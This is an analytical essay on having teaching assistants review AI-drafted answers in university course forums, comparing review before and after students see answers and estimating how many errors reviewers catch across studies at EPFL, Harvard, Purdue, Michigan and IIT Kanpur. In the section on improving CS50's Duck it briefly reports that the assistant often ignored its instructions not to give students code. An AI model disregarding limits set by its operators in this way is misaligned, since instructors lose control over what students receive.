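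These counts cover only the drafts that the instructor adopted. The instructor often tried #reply without instructions, disliked the result, deleted it and tried again with more guidance, and the counts exclude these failed attempts. They also exclude the 158 posts that the instructor handled without AIDA or left to others, including some where typing a short reply was quicker. The counts are far from an acceptance rate, because the instructor had already discarded many of the drafts that would have lowered it. A smaller bias works in the other direction, since the anonymous drafts that the instructor emptied and refilled count as heavily edited even though nothing may have been wrong with them.

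The number of edits is also a poor guide to their importance, because a comparison tool would give a corrected command no more weight than a deleted adjective. One student was setting up Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and got an error after typing "git push" because Git didn't know where to send the files. The draft ended with a list of commands, the last of which was "git push origin main". The instructor changed it to "git push -u origin main". The added "-u" makes Git remember the destination, so that plain "git push" will work from then on.

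### Questions the instructor could not answer

In Qiao and colleagues' study, the instructor reported also using AIDA, instead of searching online, when they did not know the answer to a question. The paper lists this among the tool's conveniences. But review stops working in this case, because a reviewer normally checks the draft against what they already know, and here the instructor relied on the draft for the answer.

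A single fluent AI draft gives the instructor nothing to compare it with. An online search can mislead too, but it usually turns up several pages by different people, and if they disagree, the instructor has a reason to look further.

In a programming course, the instructor can at least run the code, which shows whether it works but often not whether the explanation is right. Suppose a student asks why Java's == operator sometimes treats two strings with the same text as equal and sometimes doesn't. The reason is that == checks whether two variables refer to the same object in memory, and Java reuses one object for identical text written directly in the program. The AI's draft might instead say that == works for short strings and fails for long ones. If the instructor tests this with two short strings typed into the program and two long ones assembled while it runs, the results will appear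 to confirm the false explanation.

Qiao and colleagues don't say how many of these cases there were, and they may have been rare. A less experienced TA would presumably meet more of them than an instructor who had developed the assignments. In such cases, the honest thing is to treat the answer as unreviewed, and either find an independent source or tell the student that nobody has confirmed it.

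The instructor's use of AIDA on vague questions is easier to defend. When a student gave too little detail, the instructor sometimes had the model guess at the problem before asking for more information. Here too, the instructor couldn't be sure the draft was right. But a student who tries a suggested fix soon finds out whether it works, while one who reads a false explanation of == could believe it until the exam. A bad guess about a vague question therefore only adds a round of messages.

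### Why reviewers make changes

In *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback* (2025), Miroyan, Mitra and colleagues at Berkeley studied how much TAs edited AI answers and why. They built EdBot, which combined GPT-4 with retrieval, and had expert TAs evaluate and then improve its answers to live forum questions. Most of the edits were deletions that improved the teaching style, rather than corrections of false or irrelevant statements. Miroyan and colleagues also concluded that EdBot reduced the effort of replying.

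This fits the removals at Auckland and the EPFL instructors' complaints about wordy answers. GPT-4's facts may have been mostly right and only its style in need of work, but the edits would look the same if TAs noticed surplus paragraphs and missed false sentences. Wordiness is easy to see, whereas finding an error can mean redoing a calculation. A TA who doubts a passage may also just cut it, so some deletions that look stylistic could have removed mistakes.

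Mittal and colleagues, who attribute Edison to the same 2025 paper, later generated answers to 1,000 questions from the spring 2024 forum and had DeepSeek-V3 rate them. With GPT-4o as its model, Edison averaged 4.55 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.997 out of 3 for style, which included suitable length and the absence of direct solutions. By these ratings, there was almost nothing left for a TA to improve.

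These scores are hard to explain if TAs were editing mainly because the style was bad. But the scale had only three points, so an answer with one unnecessary paragraph could still earn full marks.

 

The TAs were probably trimming answers that were already good enough to post. Accuracy was the weaker of the two scores, so the answers presumably contained some factual errors too. Someone would have to check the published answers again to learn how many of these the TAs missed.

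Edison can now read images, such as equations and screenshots of code. Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2026) report in *Edison 3.0* that 84% of its responses need little or no editing by instructors, in a course that has served over 1,200 students across several semesters. This is the most encouraging recent figure from a live course. However, it includes lightly edited drafts as well as untouched ones, so the acceptance rate must be lower unless no drafts were lightly edited. If TAs still request drafts only when they think it appropriate, as they did in 2024, the 84% also excludes questions that they expected the system to handle badly.

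### BoilerTAI at Purdue

Sinha and colleagues tested BoilerTAI, which used GPT-4, in four first- and second-year computing courses in spring 2024. Each course had about 200 students. One TA per course had to use the tool for every forum answer they wrote, while the other TAs and the students did not know it existed.

In a survey at the end, one of the four TAs said they had to correct or significantly alter drafts "sometimes", two said "about half the time" and one said "most of the time". Three somewhat agreed that they had become more efficient, and one somewhat disagreed. All four somewhat agreed that the quality of their replies had improved.

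The Purdue drafts seem to have needed much more work than those at Auckland, although both tools used GPT-4. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since one study counted edits and the other relied on people's memories. But the Auckland instructor could also ignore AIDA when a question didn't suit it, while the Purdue TAs could not. A course that plans to use AI to draft answers to every question can expect results closer to Purdue's, at least with a model as old as GPT-4.

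Before using BoilerTAI, one TA had to work out the answer, phrase it so that the student would understand, and make sure it was correct. "Now, I mainly have to focus on only one of those three," the TA wrote, meaning correctness. The model can take over the phrasing. But except on questions they have seen many times before, it is hard to see how TAs can be sure that a draft is correct, and doesn't just look right, without working out the answer themselves.

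Sinha and colleagues also report no significant difference in how students received the AI-assisted answers and those from human instructors, but the evidence is thin. They did not survey students, to avoid alerting them to the experiment, and relied on the impressions of the four TAs, three of whom somewhat agreed that students had responded positively. The result also wouldn't apply to answers with an AI label, since the students thought a TA had written every word.

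### Dodona and the missing comparison

The Ghent course now has a tool that drafts answers for instructors to approve. It is part of Dodona, the website where students submit their code. Van Mullem and colleagues tested the tool on their 170 benchmark questions before putting it into use, which few developers of such tools do. As of their 2026 paper, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored somewhat higher than the educators' own replies but lower than the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

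Their argument for holding drafts back is partly about trust. If the university's tool gives wrong answers, students may abandon it for ChatGPT or Gemini, where instructors have no say over the replies.

Van Mullem and colleagues scored the models and the educators separately, but not the combination they recommend. Their method allows them to test that combination, since they define the "actor" under test as a model, a person or a hybrid. They leave the effect of review on accuracy, learning and response times to future research. Reviewed answers wouldn't necessarily score higher, because their judge rewards answers that cover all of an expert's points. If Ghent's educators edit mostly by cutting, as the TAs at Berkeley did, the reviewed answers could be better for students but score lower than the raw drafts.

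The nearest thing to a controlled test of this checking comes from essay feedback. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in a large economics course. FeedbackWriter, an AI tool, suggested comments, which TAs kept, edited or discarded. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than students whose feedback came from TAs alone. The gain was about half a standard deviation, like moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. TAs agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements about how the essays met the marking criteria and corrected the other 12%.

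This is good evidence that AI drafts plus human approval can work better than humans alone, but measuring how much the approval contributed would require a third group of students who received the AI's comments unchecked. Mistakes also do less harm in essay feedback than in a forum answer about a theorem, since a student can ignore a weak suggestion and still improve the essay.

### The staff-only setting in Bots++

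Instructors no longer have to build a tool to work this way. Ed's Bots++ feature drafts answers from course files and custom instructions. At the University of Pennsylvania, an administrator must first enable it and connect it to a language model, according to Penn's *Ed Discussion* guide. The instructor then chooses whether it responds only when a staff member triggers it, writes every draft as a staff-only comment, or replies to students automatically. Caltech's guide for instructors (2025) recommends staff-only comments, especially for those using Bots++ for the first time.

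Bots++ also lets staff view the material that the model received along with the question. This helps them catch retrieval errors, such as a deadline taken from last year's syllabus. The draft alone would look normal, but a reviewer who opens the source can see the wrong year at the top. Instructors can import a whole earlier run of the course as source material (this took one to two hours for a class of about 800), so the model may well receive outdated rules.

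Caltech's guide includes a sample prompt that tells the bot to ask a clarifying question before it answers. This is sensible for a chatbot that replies immediately. But if a TA reviews messages before students see them, the TA would have to approve the clarifying question and then, after the student replies, the answer, so the student could have to wait twice.

Instructors can now choose from a menu whether to check AI answers before or after students see them. An instructor who starts with staff-only drafts and finds little to correct can switch to automatic replies partway through the term, though a high acceptance rate alone wouldn't justify the switch.

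### The wait

A staff member must approve each AI answer before students can read it on the forum. Even a hurried reviewer can stop a draft that is obviously off topic or gives away graded work.

Reviewing answers before students see them delays the answers, mostly at night and on weekends. BILT (2026), the University of Bristol's institute for learning and teaching, found that around 60% of sessions with a course chatbot fell outside weekday working hours. If staff had reviewed drafts only during working hours, students in those sessions would have had to wait. A student who posted a question at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait at least 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, for an answer, even if the model drafted it within a minute.

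However, students wait no longer than they would on a forum without AI. Liu and colleagues note that human TAs often reply late to questions asked at night or on weekends. A TA who finds a draft under every question on Monday may well clear the backlog sooner than one who writes every answer from scratch.

Qiao and colleagues go further and argue that a forum is a good place for oversight because students don't expect an immediate reply there. They also worry that instant help encourages students to ask before they have thought about the problem. A student who has to wait an hour does sometimes find the bug. But in late 2026 the alternative to waiting is usually a chatbot, and a student with homework due at midnight has every reason to use it. Checking answers before students see them therefore protects students only while they stay on the forum.

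The delay also matters most for questions about graded work, where checking is most valuable. In BILT's study, 43% of the questions that students typed in their own words and researchers sorted by topic were about assessment. Students rated 81.3% of the answers about deadlines positively, but only 48.8% of those about assignments and exams that counted towards their grades. An instructor would least want to release drafts of these answers unchecked, yet students often need them the evening before the work is due. A course that holds drafts back could reduce the delay without new software by moving some of its reviewing hours to those evenings.

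## Checking answers after students have seen them

In the EPFL calculus course, a model answers forum questions almost as soon as students post them, and the instructor checks the answers later. A label marks each answer as the model's. A student stuck on an exercise on Saturday night gets help that night, but the whole class can read the answer before anyone has checked it.

### What the instructor can do with a posted answer

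Barghorn and colleagues had the instructor review each answer within 24 hours of the question. The instructor could endorse the answer as it stood, edit and then endorse it, leave it visible and add a comment, or delete it as incorrect, unclear or otherwise inappropriate.

Deleting a faulty answer works well for students who open the thread later, but it helps less when a student has already read the answer. That student may not come back, and if they do, they will find an instructor's reply that may not explain what was wrong with the answer they remember. A comment under the original answer makes the correction easier to follow. Barghorn and colleagues hope that review will make students more aware of the model's limitations, but that requires students to see what the instructor objected to.

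By 25 November 2025, 154 students had asked 569 questions, and the instructor had dealt with the answers as follows.

| Action | Share of answers | Approximate number, assuming one answer per question |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% | 150 |
| Edited and endorsed | 1.4% | 8 |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% | 157 |
| Deleted | 44.7% | 254 |

The numbers in the last column are estimates because Barghorn and colleagues give only percentages. The total number of answers must have been slightly different from 569, because no whole number out of 569 comes to exactly 44.7%.

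The instructor rarely edited answers because editing often took more effort than adding a comment or writing a new reply. The comments typically clarified an assumption or offered another line of reasoning. In those cases the instructor found the model's answer a useful starting point, so a comment usually meant that the answer was incomplete rather than wrong. Students "liked" about 70 of the answers that stayed up (22.4%).

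In interviews, the instructor said they deleted answers mostly because of a poor fit with the student's question or level, rather than factual errors. Barghorn and colleagues don't report the number of deletions for each reason, so it is unclear how many of the 254 deleted answers contained something false. The share of answers kept also varied over the term, and the researchers think this may reflect the topic or the type of question.

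### Why a mostly correct model lost nearly half its answers

Before the term began, expert raters judged 75.3% of the model's answers to test questions fully correct. That figure and the 44.7% deletion rate measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

If the model was as accurate on the live forum as in the test, 24.7% of its answers there were less than fully correct. Even if the instructor deleted all of those, the other 20 percentage points of deletions, or about 114 answers at least, would have been fully correct. The number would be higher if the instructor kept answers with only minor slips. This agrees with what the instructor said in the interviews.

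The live questions were probably harder, too. The team drew the test questions from an archive after removing questions about logistics. On the forum, students posted photographs of handwritten work, put questions in the wrong place, and asked about things unrelated to the course. The team kept changing the system during the term to handle such posts, so the log combines results from several versions.

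The instructor could also replace an answer, while the raters only had to describe it. The raters had judged 64% of the model's answers worse than the staff reply to the same question, so an instructor prepared to write a reply had a reason to delete many sound answers.

The figure 44.7% appears twice in the results by coincidence. The instructor deleted 44.7% of the live answers, and 44.7% of the test answers fully matched what the student wanted. The live and test answers were to different sets of questions.

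### How many students read an answer before it disappeared

Roughly 254 answers were on the forum, for anyone in the class to read, until the instructor deleted them. That is an average of about 1.6 for each student who asked a question. A simple formula gives the number of times students read such answers:

exposure = *W* × *R*(*t*)

*W* is the number of wrong answers and *R*(*t*) is the average number of students who read each one before a review that comes *t* hours after the question. The student who asked can be expected to read the answer straight away. If *r* other students open the thread every hour, then

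*R*(*t*) = 1 + *rt*

Barghorn and colleagues don't report how many students read each thread, so *r* has to be an assumption, though studies of other forums provide some basis for it. Maciejewski's *An Online Discussion Forum in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2014) reports that in a large first-year course at the University of British Columbia, 64% of students never asked a question but 80% viewed more than 50 posts. If 80% of EPFL's 610 students each read 50 of the 569 threads, the average thread would have about 43 readers by late November. *Evaluating Discussion Boards on BlackBoard as a Collaborative Learning Tool* (2012) gives a similar figure of about 50 views per message, though that includes repeat visits.

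Most of those readers would arrive after the first day. If one other student opens the thread every two hours (*r* = 0.5), two students will have read the answer by the time an instructor reviews it after two hours, and 13 will have read it if the review happens after 24 hours.

However, students don't arrive at a steady rate. *Structural limitations of learning in a crowd* (2014), a study of online courses with thousands of learners, found that forum viewing came in bursts, some triggered by course milestones. EPFL attaches its threads to individual exercises, so many students may open the same thread on the evening before homework is due. The lower half of the table assumes that ten other students read the answer in the first two hours and two more over the rest of the day.

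| Assumed pattern of reading | Delay before review | Assumed readers per answer | Readings of the 254 deleted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 hours | 2 | about 500 |
| Steady | 24 hours | 13 | about 3,300 |
| Burst before a deadline | 2 hours | 11 | about 2,800 |
| Burst before a deadline | 24 hours | 13 | about 3,300 |

Reviewing answers after two hours instead of 24 prevents about 85% of the exposure if students read them at a steady rate, but only about 15% if they read them in a burst. Faster review therefore helps least just before a deadline, when an instructor would most want it. Even the fastest review after release cannot bring the total much below 254, because the students who asked have already read their answers.

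These figures overstate how many students read something false, since many of the deleted answers were correct but unsuitable. If 12.7% of answers on the live forum were incorrect, as in the test, that would be about 72 answers, and students would have read them about 940 times with a 24-hour delay before review. The instructor kept about 315 good answers. On the same assumptions, students would have read those about 4,100 times before the review, without having to wait for it.

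### The claim that students face no risk

Barghorn and colleagues see no potential risks to students because the instructor verifies or writes the final answer. This may fairly describe what the forum contains the next day, but it leaves out the hours before, when students can see answers the instructor hasn't checked. Barghorn and colleagues also assume that students come back to read the final answer.

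The evidence suggests that students often miss bad answers, which makes any delay before an instructor checks them matter more. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 177 people learned introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific mistakes. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had an online textbook and a search engine and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

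Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for a beginner. The researchers designed the errors to affect the topic participants were practising, so a typical slip in a forum answer would do less damage. Nobody corrected the errors the next day either, but by then a correction wouldn't have helped with the practice problems participants had already got wrong.

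Students can miss errors in an AI answer even after being warned that it is wrong. *VArsity* (2025) describes an assignment in which 30 power engineering students had to find three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1 model. They knew that the solution was wrong, but while 11 found all three errors, seven found none. One student solved the problem without looking at the AI's solution, arrived at the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to proceed.

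However, wrong AI feedback may sometimes help students learn. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on maths problems to get either no feedback or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who had none, but were also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

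I would not take much comfort from this for a course forum.

Students soon notice when a source is always wrong, but the EPFL model's errors were probably harder to spot because it was right about three-quarters of the time and used the course's own notation. The group of learners whose situation was closest to a forum received wrong feedback half the time and showed no significant gain.

Reviewing an answer after students have seen it can't undo some kinds of harm. Professors at EPFL often set questions whose answers they reveal only on a later date, and according to EPFL's *STAGE*, the developers of another of the university's forum bots had to keep it from giving those answers away early. If a bot does reveal a solution, students who read it will still know it after the post is deleted.

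Labeling answers as not yet checked should help a little. For its Tutor Bot, which runs on Ed and is separate from the calculus system, EPFL tells students not to rely on an answer unless teaching staff have commented on it, validated it or approved it. But this advice protects only the students who follow it, and they have to wait for a reviewer. In the calculus course, 39% of surveyed students said they trusted the model's answers without double-checking them.

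Students can rely on a wrong answer before an instructor corrects it, but this risk is smaller than with a chatbot that no instructor reviews. ChatGPT can also give a student a wrong answer, and no instructor will later delete it or add a comment.

### Checking only when a student asks

Some systems save staff time by having a person step in only at the student's request. According to UBC's *Welcome to HelpMe*, students using the HelpMe platform first get a chatbot's answer and can click a button to notify the course staff if they still need help. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a four-week programming course with 82 students. The AI gave a hint, and students who wanted more help could forward the request to an instructor, who saw their code and comments next to the hint.

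This is a sensible way to help students who know they are still stuck, but a poor way to find errors, because a student who believes a wrong answer has no reason to click the button. If students report errors as rarely as they did in the Stevens experiment, staff will not hear about most errors.

### Harvard's CS50

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, also posts AI answers first and has staff check them afterwards. *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, describes the course's assistant, the CS50 Duck. The Duck chats with students on its own website and in their code editor, and answers questions on the course's Ed forum.

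When a student starts a thread on Ed, the software checks that it is a question, that no staff member wrote it, and that it belongs to a category the Duck is allowed to answer. It removes personal information and searches 30-second segments of the lecture captions for relevant passages. GPT-4 writes an answer, which appears on the forum immediately. Staff can then endorse, amend or delete it.

In summer 2023, with about 70 students enrolled, the Duck posted 64 answers. A senior staff member who had not worked on the software judged 22 of the 25 answers about course content correct (88%), and 30 of the 39 about administration (77%). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's outdated knowledge of the syllabus. That is plausible, particularly because lecture captions are unlikely to contain this year's rules, but with so few answers the difference could also be due to chance.

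That autumn, staff endorsed 70 of the Duck's 180 answers, or 39%. Liu and colleagues doubt that its accuracy had fallen that much. Students asked an average of 0.28 questions each on Ed, down from 0.89 a year earlier, probably because they could now chat with the Duck directly. The questions that still reached the forum may have been the hard ones that the Duck had already failed to answer in chat.

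A simpler reason not to read 39% as an accuracy rate is that an answer without an endorsement may still be good. A staff member may have rejected it, thought it was fine and moved on, or never opened it. Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers staff amended or deleted. EPFL's log is more informative because the instructor had to choose an action for every answer. The instructor endorsed 26.3% of answers unchanged, a lower share than CS50's 39%, but kept another 29% with an edit or a comment.

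### Using staff feedback to improve the AI

Deleting an answer fixes only that answer. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried to use staff judgement to improve all later answers. They had found that the Duck often did not follow its instructions to avoid giving students code. About 22% of its messages, in a record of 10 million, contained a block of code. They also considered it impractical for teaching fellows (CS50's TAs) to read the Duck's answers by hand in a large course.

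In summer 2024, the Duck answered 50 real student questions twice each, once with its existing instructions and once with new instructions to ask leading questions. Twenty-nine teaching fellows then made 1,309 comparisons between the paired answers. They preferred the new version when students wanted code written (54% to 41%) but the old one when students wanted help with debugging (53% to 46%). The old version tended to help too readily, and the new one often didn't help enough.

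The team then built two more versions, one with four example conversations in its instructions and the other fine-tuned on 50 examples. In autumn 2024, 72 teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale held conversations with pairs of versions and made 480 comparisons. They preferred each new version to the original about 60% of the time.

The improvement is modest, and it was judged by teaching fellows' preferences, which may not match what is accurate or helps students learn. The comparisons were also of the Duck's chat answers, so they don't show how much its forum answers improved. Still, most courses could collect 50 good examples, and a course that reviews forum answers already produces them.

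UBC's HelpMe stores answers that staff have validated and retrieves them for later questions. Lawrence reports in *HelpMe* that this made the chatbot's answers 24.5% more factually correct than using course material alone. At EPFL, the instructor met the developers every week to discuss problems, and those meetings led them to add image reading and separate prompts for different types of question.

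This kind of feedback comes too late for the student who read the bad answer. The gains may not last either, because the underlying model can change. When CS50 moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the share of messages containing code unexpectedly rose from 20% to 25%. An instructor who stops reviewing after a good term could be relying on results from a model no longer in use.

### Which order to choose

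EPFL's *AI tutors to help answer questions in your course* (2025), which advertises the university's chatbots to its teachers, calls having TAs review answers before students see them the "safer approach". It is safer, but instructors also have to consider what students lose by waiting.

Let *p* be the share of answers that a reviewer would withdraw, *b* the average benefit to a student of reading a good answer early, and *h* the average harm of reading a bad one. If good and bad answers attract equally many readers, the number of readers cancels out, and releasing answers first is better when

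(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*

At EPFL's deletion rate, *p* = 0.447, showing answers before review is better only if the harm from a bad answer is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a good one. If reviewers withdrew one answer in ten, the harm could be up to nine times the benefit before holding answers back became better. Nobody has measured *b* or *h*, so the formula can't determine which approach is better for any particular course. But the choice depends heavily on the share of answers that reviewers would withdraw, which a course can measure by holding answers back for the first few weeks and keeping a log like EPFL's.

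The benefit of an early answer depends on how long students would otherwise wait. Maciejewski reports that in a typical large mathematics course at UBC, instructors or classmates replied in about 25 minutes on average, so posting unchecked answers there would have helped students little. It would help a lot at a weekend, when no staff are available until Monday. CS50 is unusual in that its students can get an unreviewed answer from the Duck's chat at any hour, so holding back forum answers for review would protect only the students who chose to wait.

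The harm a wrong answer can do before staff correct it depends mostly on the question. A student given a wrong deadline can lose marks, and staff can correct the error in seconds, so it makes sense to hold back answers about course rules until staff have checked them. It also makes sense to hold back answers about graded exercises and any question whose solution is still secret. Explanations of concepts for ungraded exercises are better suited to immediate release, since the student has time to read a correction. Tiffany Li, who led the Stevens study, suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and using them later, such as when students are preparing for a test. A course could follow this advice by holding back answers about the current week's material and releasing those about earlier topics immediately.

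A course can check some kinds of answers before students see them and others afterward. The CS50 Duck answers only certain categories of question, and EPFL's Tutor Bot doesn't answer questions in a category reserved for humans. The EPFL calculus system already sorts questions by type, and its model handled explanations much better than hints or checks of a student's work. Nearly half of its answers were deleted, so the course would probably have done better to post explanations immediately and hold hints and checks for the instructor to review.

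## Whether reviewers notice wrong answers

Review before or after release protects students only from errors the reviewer notices. The EPFL raters found subtle mistakes, but they worked under better conditions than a TA clearing a forum queue, and very few studies have measured how many errors such a TA catches.

### Catch rate and acceptance rate

Suppose a hypothetical course gets 1,140 questions in a semester, as the Ghent course did, and 9% of the model's draft answers are wrong. Reviewers fix or remove half of the wrong drafts. They also edit a fifth of the correct ones, mostly to shorten them.

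| | Approved unchanged | Edited or removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts | 830 | 207 | 1,037 |
| Wrong drafts | 51 | 52 | 103 |
| All drafts | 881 | 259 | 1,140 |

Reviewers caught 52 of the 103 drafts in the row of wrong drafts, a catch rate of about 50%. They accepted 881 of the 1,140 drafts in the bottom row, an acceptance rate of 77%.

The acceptance rate depends only slightly on how well reviewers catch errors. In this course, it would be 82% if they missed every wrong draft and 73% if they caught every one. A slightly wordier model could change the rate by as much, because reviewers would have more to trim.

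If *N* is the number of questions, *q* the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* the catch rate, then

wrong answers that reach students = *N* × *q* × (1 − *c*)

Here that is 1,140 × 0.09 × 0.5, or about 51. Halving the model's error rate would help students as much as raising the catch rate from 50% to 75%. The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce themselves. An edit counts as a catch only if it removes the error, so a TA who cuts two paragraphs but leaves the false sentence has missed it.

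### What a course's log leaves out

A forum's log records that reviewers approved 881 drafts and changed 259, but not how many drafts in each group were wrong. To find the errors that reviewers missed, someone else has to recheck the answers they approved.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in British schools with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Some pupils who got a question wrong entered a text chat with a tutor. In a randomly selected share of these chats, LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The tutors did the same job as a course forum's reviewers, though in tutoring chats.

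The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 2,691 of 3,617 drafts unchanged (74.4%). The LearnLM Team reports that five drafts (0.1%) contained factual errors. The people who looked for errors checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so all five errors were in those drafts. The 0.1% figure is correct only if the other 2,691 drafts had none.

The published figures don't show how many errors the tutors missed. If every approved message was correct, as assumed, the tutors caught all five errors. If 1% of the approved messages were wrong, the tutors missed another 27 and caught only 16% of the errors.

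As at Auckland, the size of an edit doesn't indicate whether it corrected an error. A tutor fixed one of the five errors by changing a 2 to a 3, but nearly all the other one-character edits added, removed or swapped an emoji.

Tutors probably missed few errors in this trial. The model had the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, and its messages were about a line long. After a supervised LearnLM session, 93.0% of pupils got their question right on the second attempt, compared with 91.2% after a session with a human tutor alone. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2% and 60.7%, though a gap that size could be due to chance. Pupils who had read many false messages would probably have done worse. But if the model rarely made mistakes, pupils would have done just as well without a tutor approving its messages.

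When errors are rare, even a careful recheck may not show what share of them reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, uses the standard statistical rule that after *n* checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If an independent reader rechecked 300 of the approved LearnLM messages and found no errors, up to about 1% of the approved messages could still be wrong, and the catch rate could be anywhere between 16% and 100%.

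### The trial at IIT Kanpur

*Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) directly examined what TAs do with wrong AI feedback. The trial involved 185 students in an introductory C course at IIT Kanpur, a large public university in India. It took place during a graded three-hour lab with two questions on pointers and linked lists. TAs normally walk around the room during these labs. For the trial, a student whose program failed a test could click a "Get Help" button and optionally type a question.

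GPT-4 Turbo received the student's program, the problem description, the test results and any question the student asked, and wrote comments on the lines it flagged as wrong. On the first problem, these comments went straight to the student. On the harder second problem, a TA answered every request. Some TAs received the AI's comments as a draft they could approve, edit, delete or add to.

The AI's comments were either direct hints (the default style) or questions (the Socratic style), such as what the student should check before removing an item from a stack.

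| Question | Source of the feedback | Students who asked for help | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, default style | 23 | 44 |
| 1 | AI, Socratic style | 23 | 49 |
| 2 | TA with default-style drafts | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | TA with Socratic drafts | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | TA alone | 13 | 17 |

Most of the class never asked for help. Students did not know about the groups, and the researchers delayed the AI's comments on the first question so that students could not identify them by their speed.

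Ahmed and colleagues then checked all the feedback by hand. GPT-4 Turbo had hallucinated in ten of the 115 requests it handled (8.7%). One of the 17 replies from TAs working alone was also wrong and misleading.

The TAs who received drafts added their own comments to about 83% of the replies. But they never deleted anything the AI had written, and only one TA edited the AI's text before sending it. Ahmed and colleagues describe some of the TAs as complacent and conclude that human review is unlikely to eliminate all hallucinations.

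The trial supports the conclusion that TAs can miss errors, since a single missed error is enough to show this, but it is too small to establish that they hardly ever catch them.

Only 22 requests went to TAs with drafts, so at a hallucination rate of 8.7%, about two of those drafts would have contained a hallucination. There were probably at least two, since Ahmed and colleagues found hallucinations in the feedback of every group, including both groups with AI-assisted TAs. If a TA catches each error with probability *c*, the chance of missing both is (1 − *c*)², which falls to 5% when *c* is 0.78. By the usual 5% standard, missing both is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 78%. Missing five out of five would still be compatible with a catch rate of up to 45%.

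The true number of hallucinated drafts may have been higher than two, because 93 of the 115 requests were about the easier question.

Some further evidence suggests that the TAs missed errors. Ahmed and colleagues put the AI's precision at 0.87, so presumably about one comment in eight was incorrect in some way. They don't give the number of comments per draft, but if it was three, the TAs saw 66 comments, of which about nine were incorrect, and deleted none. Even if the one TA's edit fixed one of the nine, a catch rate above about 43% would be hard to reconcile with these results. This calculation assumes that the nine comments are independent, which is generous because a handful of TAs may have handled all 22 requests.

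However, a TA could have noticed a wrong comment and added a correct one next to it instead of removing it. That would have been a poor correction, because it gave the student two conflicting hints. The TAs were also using an unfamiliar tool while students in a graded lab waited for help. Haste can't be the whole explanation, though, because the TAs with Socratic drafts took longer to reply than those without AI.

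The comparison with unaided TAs is also imperfect, because the researchers suspect that two of them used ChatGPT on their own. Both sent unusually long replies in flawless English. Still, the experts rated the replies of AI-assisted TAs as more accurate and helpful than those of TAs working alone. A course could reasonably prefer the assisted replies even though TAs will not remove all of the AI's mistakes.

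### TAs who overrule the AI

The 11 TAs in the University of Michigan's essay trial, who were doing a related task, behaved very differently. They reversed 2,747 (11.3%) of GPT-4o's judgements about whether an essay met an item on the marking scheme, according to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), the full account of the trial.

Working out the catch rate also requires knowing how many judgements were wrong. The researchers had an expert mark 60 of the essays by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 items. If it was equally accurate when it assisted the TAs, about 15.4% of its judgements were wrong. The TAs changed 11.3%, so they would have caught at most 73% of the errors, even if every change was right. The researchers also report an average of 2.83 changes per essay, or about 8% of the judgements, which would lower the maximum to about half.

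The estimate is rough, since the expert will have made mistakes too and some of the TAs' changes may have been wrong. It is still useful because it concerns errors that a model made in a real course. A catch rate of up to a half or three-quarters would be far higher than the Kanpur trial suggests, but still much too low to support a guarantee to students.

The Michigan TAs were well placed to catch wrong judgements. They had all earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback. The software highlighted the essay sentences that each judgement relied on. TAs also had a reason to correct the judgements, because they determined students' scores.

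In interviews, the TAs said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. They found that GPT-4o tended to be too strict, which they preferred to leniency. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," one explained. Reviewers of forum drafts usually face this risk, because nothing about a wrong draft suggests a problem.

The TAs made more than four changes per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. The researchers credit a clearer marking scheme, though the TAs would also have made fewer changes if they had stopped checking. Complacency is less likely because the two groups of TAs swapped tools between assignments, so those who had the AI's help on the second assignment were new to it and had not spent weeks learning to trust it.

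An automated check, which agreed closely with human raters, found that 97.6% of the AI-assisted comments students received were accurate, compared with 96.0% of those TAs wrote alone.

AI drafts even helped TAs at Princeton catch their own grading mistakes. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 TAs in a machine learning course with 88 students. The TAs graded each answer first and then, for a random half of the submissions, saw an AI draft of some feedback. In 3.9% of those cases, TAs said the draft made them think they should have given a lower grade. One TA described going back and finding an error that the AI had spotted and they had missed.

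The Princeton TAs rarely copied the drafts word for word. But feedback was optional in this course, so a busy TA could ignore a draft. One said that near the end of the semester they stopped reading the drafts and just graded. Students missed only some extra advice. On a forum where every question needs a reply, an equally busy TA might approve the draft unread.

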